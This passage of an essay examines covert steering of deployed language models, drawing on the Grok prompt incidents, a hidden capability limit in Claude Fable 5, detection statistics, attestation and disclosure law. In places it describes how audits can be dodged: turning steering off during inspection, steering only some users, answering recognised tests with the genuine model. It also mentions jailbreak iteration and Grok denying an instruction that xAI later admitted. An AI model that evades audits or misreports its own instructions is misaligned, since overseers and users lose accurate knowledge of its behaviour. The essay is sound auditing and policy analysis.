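A model can invent a prompt, so leaked text needs confirmation. In May, Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the new instruction, but Platformer warned readers not to trust it. Grok replied to another user that xAI had given it no such instruction and blamed its training data. In both February and May, xAI's admission confirmed what Grok's replies had led outsiders to suspect.

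Even a genuine prompt doesn't show who wrote it or why. Nothing in Grok's instructions could confirm or refute xAI's claim that an employee had acted alone. A genuine prompt may also have nothing to do with the behaviour that made people look for it. Outsiders who can use the same model with their own prompt can test this by asking it the same questions with and without the suspicious sentence and comparing the answers. Finally, a complete and accurate prompt doesn't show whether the deployer is also using a vector.

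If xAI had caused the May answers with a vector, users would still have noticed them, as they noticed Golden Gate Claude's fixation on a bridge, but they would have had more trouble finding the cause. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media suspected the system prompt because editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's answers if side effects don't matter. A deployer can switch on a ready-made vector just as quickly, so speed would no longer be a reason to suspect the prompt over a vector.

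The February rule would have been much harder to discover. An answer that leaves out Musk's name looks normal, especially when people disagree about who belongs on the list. If the rule had not been printed, users could only have suspected it existed, and xAI could have replied that Grok had weighed its sources differently that week.

### The safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A case closer to undisclosed steering came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its tests and safeguards, that it would limit the model's effectiveness when a user asked for help developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and named "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods. *Claude Fable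 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Fable 5 handled other sensitive subjects openly. If it detected a request about cybersecurity, for example, it passed the request to a weaker model and told the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the announcement of Fable 5 described these visible safeguards but left out the invisible one. Researchers found it on page 13 of the system card and protested. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now lists the change in its changelog and describes a switch to an Opus model in place of the invisible safeguard.

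Outsiders learned of this control because Anthropic disclosed it. They had only about a day to detect it from the model's answers, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that it was undetectable. Users couldn't tell from the disclosure which of their requests the safeguard had affected. Anthropic also named steering vectors only as one of several examples, so the disclosure doesn't establish that it ever used one.

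Secrecy also makes a control's mistakes harder to correct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users had helped Anthropic improve earlier safeguards by complaining about blocked requests that were harmless, and that nobody can complain about a block they don't know about. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one reader had Fable 5 check the mathematics in a research paper and saw a notice that a weaker model had taken over. The work was good enough that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice.

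A journalist at Understanding AI noticed another mistake when the question "What is protein?" triggered a visible downgrade. Soon afterward, the same question got a normal answer.

Documents about a model's training would not have helped users predict the hidden safeguard. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* observes that, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about any way it is not helping fully. Anthropic added a control that worked against this without changing the constitution. Forethought also expects changes of this kind to be easier to conceal than changes in training, since a company can make them quickly, reverse them, and apply them to very few people.

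### Why outputs do not identify the cause

Suppose an auditor finds that a general-purpose assistant recommends Alder's kettle more often than it used to. The deployer may have added a steering vector or a logit policy, but it may also have retrained the model, rewritten the system prompt, or started retrieving different web pages. An auditor can use statistics to detect a change in behaviour, but usually needs other information to identify the cause. Camargo gives a short proof of this.

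In the kettle example, a logit policy with λs(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w)) turned the model's own distribution P into the operator's target Q. This works for any Q that gives a positive probability only to tokens that P also allows, because

P(w) · exp(ln(Q(w) / P(w))) = P(w) · Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w)

The probabilities in Q already add up to one, so the usual rescaling changes nothing and the steered system produces Q. Suppose a second system's model has different weights and produces Q without any policy. An auditor who sends both systems the same question receives answers from the same distribution. Collecting more answers gives the auditor a better estimate of Q, but no evidence about which system produced them. If the assistant recommends the kettle at a rate of 0.50, it may be a steered model whose rate without steering is 0.40, or an unsteered model whose training data contained more praise of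 Alder.

The condition on Q is needed because multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero. The condition excludes very little, since the formula that converts logits into probabilities never gives exactly zero.

Camargo calls the result deliberately simple. It uses nothing specific to language and would apply to any two machines with identical outputs. The existence of the second model deserves more scrutiny, because it would have to match the steered model on every question, not just one, for the two to be indistinguishable. A company could get close by fine-tuning a model on the steered model's answers. Small differences would probably remain, but an auditor without either model wouldn't know what to look for.

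The proof depends on the auditor's limited view of the system. If the deployer claims to run an openly released model without changes, the auditor can download that model and compare it with the deployed one. A clear difference disproves the claim, although it doesn't show whether the deployer used a vector, a prompt or new weights.

Access to log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities for possible next tokens, is of limited help on its own, because the two systems in the proof would produce the same ones. It helps more when the auditor also knows how the model is built. An ordinary model computes all its logits from one final vector, which limits the patterns they can form. A logit policy that raises the scores of a few brand names will usually produce a pattern outside those limits, so an auditor may be able to detect it in principle. A steering vector added at an earlier layer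 keeps the logits within the limits, because the model still computes them from the final vector in the normal way.

Someone with access to the server can answer the question directly by setting the steering coefficient to zero and asking about kettles again.

### How many answers detection takes

An auditor who only wants to know whether behaviour has changed can count recommendations in two groups of answers, such as answers from before and after a suspected change. The number needed in each group is approximately

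n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (the significance level), and z₂ = 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (its power).

For rates of 0.40 and 0.50, (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. The auditor therefore needs 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 answers per group. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples n.

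| Rate without steering | Rate with steering | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 385 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | about 1,530 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | about 9,500 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | about 37,800 |

A customer could not come close to collecting this many answers by hand, but an organisation could manage it. At one cent per answer, even the comparison between 0.40 and 0.42 would cost about $190. An auditor who can run an unsteered copy as often as necessary can treat the copy's rate as known. The auditor then needs answers only from the service, about half as many as each group would otherwise require.

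The formula assumes independent answers, but if the auditor asks 20 times with each wording, answers to the same wording will resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 385 to about 1,120. Using one wording throughout avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to that wording.

Knowing what to ask is usually harder. An auditor who doesn't suspect kettles in particular might test 1,000 products, and at a 5% significance level about 50 would raise false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the auditor could use a significance level of 0.005% for each product. Detecting a change from 0.40 to 0.50 would then take about 1,180 answers per group, or 2.4 million for all the products.

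An operator can make detection harder by steering only some users. If it raises the rate from 0.40 to 0.50 for one user in ten, the average rises to 0.41, and an auditor who samples users at random needs about 37,800 answers per group to detect the change. Camargo suggests repeating tests across languages, locations and account histories, which helps if one of the test accounts is among the steered users.

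A narrow control might rarely appear in ordinary use. At the Fable 5 figure of 0.03% of traffic, an auditor would have to draw about 10,000 requests at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Someone who already knew about the safeguard could have asked about training infrastructure straight away, but would still have needed a comparison. If the safeguard had lowered a researcher's success rate on coding tasks from 60% to 50%, detecting the drop would again have taken about 385 tasks with the safeguard and 385 without.

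### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Counting recommendations works only if the auditor has chosen the right behaviour to count. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, takes a more general approach for models with published weights. The auditor sends the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy, then tests whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The test uses a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

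MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(y, r)]

Here y and y′ are answers from the service, r and r′ are answers from the reference copy, and k measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which they match. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble one another, and MMD² is zero apart from chance variation. Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 within each set of answers but 0.45 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.90 = 0.10, which would point to a difference if the samples were large enough.

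A simple version of the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, using an average of only 10 answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of the services differed from the weights Meta had released.

These results don't show that those 11 services were steering their users, because the test also detects differences that arise when a provider compresses a model to save money, uses different software, or makes a mistake in its settings. A system prompt can change the result too. Alder Kitchen's assistant would differ from plain Llama even if the shop had only told it to be polite, so the test suits services that claim to run a model unmodified. The test can also miss a vector that acts only on questions about kettles if none of the auditor's prompts mentions kettles.

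In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues examined providers that substitute a different model and try to avoid detection. They concluded that subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model, are hard to detect from output text alone, as are substitutions made for only some requests. A provider that recognises a standard test can also answer it with the genuine model. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services don't offer them.

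Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. They can save its answers and compare them with later ones, but this works only if the steering began after they saved the first set. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expected a well-funded competitor to recognise the weakened answers after a few hours of study. Another doubted it, because a competitor who has never seen the model's full-strength answers has nothing to compare them with.

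### Mirrored questions

Auditors without a reference copy can still check whether an assistant treats similar things alike. Camargo proposes asking it many times to compare two brands, naming each brand first in half of the prompts, because a model may favour whichever name comes first.

Suppose the assistant prefers Alder to Birch in 70% of answers when the question names Alder first and in 50% when it names Birch first. The average of 60% is 10 percentage points above an even split, which suggests a preference for Alder. The order of the names moves the rate 10 points to either side of that average. An auditor who asked only the version with Alder first would have measured a 20-point preference, twice the averaged estimate.

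Alder's kettle may simply be better. To allow for this, the auditor can supply the facts and swap them as well, giving Alder's price and noise level to Birch in half the questions. If the recommendation follows the name instead of the facts, the assistant has a brand preference. That preference could still come from training data in which people praise Alder more often, so the limit that Camargo's proof describes also applies to mirrored questions. Camargo proposes the test but reports no results from it.

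Political framing needs another measure, because there is no product to count. Camargo suggests using a model that represents the meaning of a text as a vector, then calculating

ΔS = average of [cos(E(y), E(F⁺)) − cos(E(y), E(F⁻))]

where E(y) is the vector for an answer, and E(F⁺) and E(F⁻) are the vectors for two ways of framing the subject. In the earlier example about regulation, F⁺ could stress compliance costs and F⁻ consumer protection. If an answer's similarity to the two is 0.62 and 0.55, it contributes 0.07. The score alone doesn't establish bias, because nobody can say what a neutral assistant would score. A change between two dates, or a difference between two groups of users who ask the same question, is more informative.

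### The case for inside access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than inputs and outputs, and describes two further kinds of access. White-box access to the weights and activations lets auditors search more effectively for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal computation, and fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access covers related material such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

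An auditor with the deployment code could find the line that adds a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the activations. An auditor who also had the model could run the same 1,000 questions with α at its normal value and at zero. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the vector, because nothing else would have changed. The auditor would still have to choose questions that bring out the effect. Records of the examples used to build the vector would help with this choice, although they can mislead if someone has tampered with the examples.

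Developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse wider access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, deployment code may contain trade secrets, and logs can contain customers' conversations. Casper and colleagues accept that wider access carries these kinds of risks and discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could run approved experiments through a restricted interface, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement.

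Secrecy can also protect a safeguard from attack. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls this the best argument for Anthropic's original decision, though Anthropic did not offer it in the system card. Automated jailbreaks improve a message over many attempts, and an attacker can tell from a visible block which attempts failed. The attacker learns much less from a slightly worse answer. The essay asks why Anthropic did not then also hide its cybersecurity safeguards, since misuse seems more dangerous in that area.

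This is a good reason not to tell every user exactly what triggers a safeguard, but a weaker reason to hide the safeguard from an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality, because that auditor can check it without giving attackers any feedback.

An inspection also covers only the system the developer presents. Camargo points out that a deployer can change its steering policy under the same model name, so a finding may be out of date within days. The deployer can also turn steering off (α = 0) for the inspection and restore it afterwards, unless the auditor can return unannounced or obtain technical proof of what the server is running.

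## What disclosure, verification and law can require

Between inspections of Alder Kitchen's servers, outsiders depend on what the shop publishes, what it can prove about those servers, and what records it keeps. Law can require all three, though US federal guidance on what AI vendors should disclose mentions system prompts but not steering vectors.

### What a deployer could publish about a vector

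A shop can disclose a system prompt by publishing the text. To disclose a vector, it could publish any of several things, each of which allows different checks.

| What the shop publishes | What a reader can check | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that it steers the assistant | Nothing directly, but the reader knows that any published prompt is incomplete | What the steering is for |
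| The purpose | Whether the answers fit it | Whether the vector has other effects |
| The examples behind the vector | Whether they suit the purpose and, with the model's weights, whether they produce this vector | Whether someone planted a hidden effect in them |
| Test results | Whether the live assistant gives similar results | How it behaves on other questions |
| The vector, its layer, token positions and coefficient | With the weights, how any answer changes when the steering is off | Whether the live assistant uses this vector |

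A sentence about the vector's purpose is probably the most useful disclosure for customers. If Alder Kitchen states on its website that it steers its assistant away from naming other retailers, a customer knows to look elsewhere for a cheaper kettle. But the sentence is only a claim, and it would still be true if the vector also made the assistant play down safety recalls.

Test results are easier to check than the claim, because outsiders can use the live assistant to repeat the half of the test done with the steering on. Suppose the shop reports that the assistant names a rival in 2% of answers to a published set of questions. If a journalist asks 100 of those questions and nine answers name a rival, the report is almost certainly wrong or out of date. With a true rate of 2%, nine or more such answers would occur in fewer than one in a thousand trials of this size. The journalist can't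 repeat the half done with the steering off unless the shop uses an openly released model.

Disclosing the vector would allow the most thorough check, but only by people who can run the model. For a closed model, those people are the developer and anyone the developer gives access.

### Why an equivalent prompt is only approximate

A deployer might prefer to publish a written prompt that has the same effect as the steering vector, because anyone could understand it. But Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, no prompt puts the model in exactly the same internal state as steering does.

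A model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited context window, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. Activations can vary continuously, so the ones that prompts can produce are isolated points with gaps between them. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points, and no prompt can match the result unless it lands exactly on another of them.

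To show that this has probability zero, the researchers define

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

where Θ is the model's weights, r′ is the activation for a candidate prompt without steering, r is the activation for the original prompt just before the software adds the vector, and v is the vector, which engineers compute from the same model. If the two states match, g is zero. The function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of weights has no chance of hitting it. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero, and this rules out the first possibility.

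A toy model with a single weight θ illustrates this. Suppose the original prompt produces the activation θ, the candidate prompt produces θ², and the vector added to the original activation is 1. The two states match only if θ² = θ + 1, which means θ must be (1 ± √5)/2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either value.

Real models use trained weights, but training starts from random ones. The proof relies on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, which showed that a finite number of training steps does not make different prompts produce the same internal state. The result holds for random vectors and for vectors made by averaging. Engineers could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would then almost surely differ at the next token.

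Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Their program tried every token in the vocabulary at each position and kept the one that reproduced the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompt every time from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers made it pick the nearest token anyway, it usually produced the user's own question. For Alder Kitchen, the text closest to the steered state could therefore be the customer's question about kettles, with no mention of rival shops.

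The proof is about exact internal states, but a published prompt only needs to produce similar answers, which different states can do. In another experiment, a prompt with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour eventually made a model behave similarly, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones. SysVec's answers scored almost as well as those from the prompt it replaced. The proof also does not rule out near matches or cover the rounding of numbers in real computers, although a test with a heavily rounded model still found no match.

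An equivalent prompt can therefore be a fair description of a vector, but the deployer has to test how closely their effects match. Alder Kitchen could run the same 1,000 questions with the vector and with the published prompt, then report how often one version names a rival and the other doesn't. Without that figure, a reader can't know whether the prompt leaves out any of the vector's effects.

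### Attestation, step by step

None of these disclosures proves that the live assistant uses the control the shop described. Attestation is cryptographic proof that a server ran a stated model with a stated configuration. It depends on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one number in the file produces a completely different string. Camargo proposes a signed record of this form:

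R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is the hash function, θ the model's weights, I the steering policy, S the settings of the sampler that picks each token, C the serving code and t the time. K is the signing key. The steering policy includes any vectors, logit policies and filters. For Alder Kitchen, the process could run as follows:

1. The shop loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents the server's operator cannot secretly alter.
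2. The environment computes a hash for the weights, the vector with its layer and coefficient, the sampler settings and the code.
3. It signs these hashes and the time with a key that the shop cannot copy.
4. A customer's software, or an auditor's, checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones the shop has published.
5. The shop signs each later change to the policy and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite without leaving a trace.

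If the shop doubles α, the hash of its policy changes. If it sets α to 0 for an inspection and restores it that evening, the log has two new entries. An auditor who has tested the vector once can rely on the result until the hash changes, which solves much of the problem of findings going out of date.

A hash does not show what a file does, so customers who compare hashes learn only whether the shop is running the same policy as before. Someone still has to examine the policy. A server can produce a valid signature for a vector used to cheat its users, and Camargo states that attestation cannot establish whether a policy is politically neutral, commercially fair or legal.

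The record also covers only what the environment hashes. An operator could write code that reads a list of sponsored brands from a database, and the list could change daily without changing the code's hash. Camargo's outline of a fuller manifest adds hashes for the hidden system prompt and the retrieval setup, and a careful auditor would also want a hash of any such list. An operator could also attest one server and answer customers from another. To prevent this, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the attested environment. Even then, customers have to trust the company that made the processor.

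Camargo presents the scheme as a possible framework and names no provider that offers it. Under the scheme, authorised auditors could inspect the vector file while everyone else saw only its hash, so a deployer could keep the vector secret from the public.

### Review inside the company

Steering also makes it harder for the deployer's own staff to check one another's work. In a review of prompt changes, like the one xAI promised after Grok's answers in May 2025, a colleague can object to a particular sentence, but they would have to test a new steering vector before they could judge it.

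Good records would narrow the difference. For each vector, Alder Kitchen could keep:

- its purpose in plain words, with any exceptions;
- the examples behind it, and the instructions that a person or model followed to write them;
- the model version, layer, token positions, coefficient and file hash;
- the test results;
- the names of the person who requested it and the person who approved it, and a date for the next review.

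The two names should be different, since xAI blamed both of its 2025 prompt incidents on an employee acting without approval. The approver also needs enough authority to refuse a sales manager. If a customer complains, the shop can find out who decided that the assistant should stay silent about other shops, and why.

The shop would check a prompt by reading it, but it would check a steering vector with regression tests, which engineers repeat after every change to catch anything it has broken. It would run a fixed set of questions without a vector, with the current vector and with the proposed one. The set should include questions from customers whose kettles are smoking and from customers looking for bargains. It should also include arithmetic and harmful requests, because steering has caused unexpected failures on both.

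Passing a test leaves some doubt, which the shop can estimate. If the assistant fails none of n independent test questions, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

Even if a model answers 300 test questions about dangerous appliances without a failure, up to 1% of customers with such questions might still get no help. A written exception in a prompt doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, and a careful deployer would test that too, but a reviewer could at least see the exception.

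US government contracts come closest to requiring this kind of record. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. Among other things, contractors must test for political and other bias, repeat their checks every year, and give advance written notice of material changes to safety policies or content-moderation settings. On request, they must describe "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". A contractor that builds on another company's model must also disclose the nature of its modifications and how it expects them to affect the model's behaviour. That wording would cover a steering vector, although the clause doesn't mention one.

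### How current rules apply to the shop

Rules about what a system does to people generally apply whether the deployer uses a prompt or a vector, but rules that require particular documents can fail to cover a vector. The table applies several rules to two cases: the assistant on Alder Kitchen's own website, and a general-purpose assistant whose operator secretly takes money from Alder to favour its kettle.

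| Rule | Does it reach a vector? | Alder's own assistant | Paid general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation | Yes, if the effects are serious enough | Unlikely to apply | Depends on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, on transparency | Not specifically | Customers must know it is an AI | Users must know it is an AI |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Possibly, in the developer's documentation | Duties fall on the developer | Duties fall on the developer |
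| EU Digital Services Act, recommender systems | Unclear | Unlikely to apply | Unclear |
| US endorsement guides | Yes, they concern the commercial relationship | Customers can see the relationship | Strongest case for disclosure |
| US federal procurement rules | In part | Only if an agency buys it | Only if an agency buys it |

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they also meet its conditions on distorted behaviour and harm. Those conditions apply whether or not the technique uses text. The harm condition would be difficult to meet in the earlier kettle example, where steering changed 100,000 recommendations per million questions. If each changed recommendation led to a purchase and cost the buyer €3, buyers would lose €300,000 in total but only €3 each. Camargo discusses how such small effects add up,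 and concludes that undisclosed steering does not automatically violate the article.

Article 50 includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Alder Kitchen could meet it with a line at the top of the chat window, which would be true with or without the vector. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are mostly about documentation, and they apply to the companies that provide those models. They would apply more naturally to a developer that steers its own model than to a shop that adds one vector to somebody else's, but technical documentation for regulators and business customers would not tell a shopper why the assistant recommended a kettle.

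The Digital Services Act's recommender provisions require platforms to be transparent about how they rank what people see. Camargo uses them as a model for future rules, without claiming that they already cover steering. A chatbot combines ranking with writing, so it may show no list for the provider to explain. Alder Kitchen is also a shop selling its own goods, which makes it very different from the platforms the provisions address.

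The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides fit the paid assistant much better. According to Camargo, they emphasise disclosure when a commercial relationship may affect how consumers interpret a recommendation. Alder and the operator have such a relationship regardless of how the operator produces the favourable answers. On Alder's own website, customers already know whose assistant they are talking to, but they may not know that it avoids naming competitors.

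Federal purchasing rules are more specific about hidden controls. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Because the prohibition concerns outputs, it also covers steering.

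The order's disclosure provisions are weaker for this purpose. They let vendors disclose their ideological judgments through the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation", and discourage agencies from demanding weights or other sensitive technical data. A vendor using a political vector could hand over a genuine system prompt with no political content. The vendor would still be violating the neutrality principle, but the agency couldn't tell from the prompt. The vendor could also argue that the vector is sensitive technical data.

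Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into guidance for agencies. Every vendor of a language model must supply a usage policy, summary documentation, user resources and a way to report bad outputs. System prompts appear only in an optional second tier, described as "System-level prompts that provide natural language instructions", which clearly excludes a vector. A broader item in that tier covers "additional controls to modify an LLMs output", with system prompts, fine-tuning and filters as examples. A vector fits that wording, but the item applies only to vendors who did not develop the model, so it does not cover a developer who steers its own. The guidance also expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it, and Lawfare criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

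The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, considered wording that would have covered steering more clearly. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June draft that prohibited ideological manipulation through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval, system prompts or other configuration choices. The draft also allowed the government to run unannounced tests without revealing its benchmarks in advance. Such tests would have made it harder for a vendor to switch off a steering vector while the model was being tested.

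GSA removed most of that language before it issued the clause in September, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The word "configure" is broad enough to cover the use of a steering vector. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* adds that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods on request.

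The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It requires an audit trail when a system reasons, retrieves documents or takes actions in steps. The trail summarises the steps the system records, which don't include adding a vector, and contractors need not explain the model's internal reasoning. Two systems could therefore leave similar trails even if a vector had steered one of them towards a particular conclusion.

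### OpenAI's promise about advertising

When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, it made a public commitment that applies equally to vectors and prompts. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It adds that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and always labels advertisements. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying, "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

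Altman's wording is broader in one way, because it also covers companies that pay for favourable answers without buying an advertisement. Both versions rule out Probability Placement, whatever method OpenAI might use, but they are less clear about indirect influence. OpenAI could keep advertisers away from individual answers and still train ChatGPT to encourage conversations that allow more advertisements. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* makes a related point, that OpenAI now has something different to optimise for.

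Outsiders can test part of the promise that advertising does not influence a model's answers. OpenAI lets people on its free tier opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could set up matching free accounts, half with advertisements and half without, and ask the model from each account which kettle to buy. A few hundred answers per group would normally reveal a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the model recommends an advertised kettle. The test would not detect an advertiser's influence if it affected the answers in both groups equally.

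An auditor could also compare answers before and after a campaign starts, using a similar brand that does not advertise as a control:

D = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

A is the recommendation rate for the advertised brand, B is the rate for the control, and D is the change in A minus the change in B. If A rises from 0.40 to 0.47 while B rises from 0.40 to 0.42, D is 0.05. Subtracting the change in B removes shifts that affect both brands, such as those caused by a new model version. It doesn't remove the effect of a campaign that also leads to more reviews on the web, which ChatGPT might then retrieve. A positive D would justify asking OpenAI for an explanation, but it would not prove that the company had broken its promise. A D close to zero would make a large effect on the tested questions unlikely, but it would be weak evidence about other questions.

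An auditor with inside access to OpenAI could settle more by tracing whether any data about advertisers reaches the software that writes answers, running that software with and without the advertising system, and reading the contracts with advertisers. Attestation could then show that OpenAI was still running the software the auditor had examined. The auditor would need to check training separately, because a preference already in the model's weights could affect answers without any connection to the advertising system.

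### The case against disclosure

Deployers have a reasonable claim to keep the numbers in a vector secret. A competitor who obtained Alder Kitchen's vector and used the same open model could copy months of work in a minute, without collecting any answers from the shop's website. Governments have accepted similar arguments. In his guidance, Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, and GSA's June draft includes trade secret protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If the shop built the vector from customers' messages, publishing it could also expose information about those customers.

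These reasons don't justify hiding the purpose. Competitors can already see from the answers that the assistant never names another shop, so a one-sentence disclosure would reveal almost nothing new.

If a deployer published its safety vector, an attacker with the same model could add the vector to a private copy, try thousands of messages until one got through, and send only that message to the real service. A general statement that the deployer steers the model away from helping with weapons would be much less useful to the attacker. Auditors who have agreed to confidentiality could still see the details.

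Routine steering is a more practical problem. A deployer might use one vector to keep answers in a structured format, another to reduce jargon and a third to stop the model apologising, and might change them every week. Few customers would read a list of these vectors, and those who did could miss the one that mattered. Even a prominent notice may have little effect, as with the warnings and labels in the eBook experiment.

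A threshold would keep the list of disclosures short. Camargo suggests that users should be able to recognise sponsored influence when payment materially affects what a system recommends. The Department of Energy's clause sets a wider test for notices to the government, covering any change reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of the answers. Under either test, a deployer could leave out the vector that stops apologies but would have to disclose one that favours a paying brand.

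However, the deployer would have to test a vector before applying the threshold, because a vector's purpose can be a poor guide to its effects. The vector that made models answer in JSON looked like routine formatting, but it also made them easier to jailbreak.
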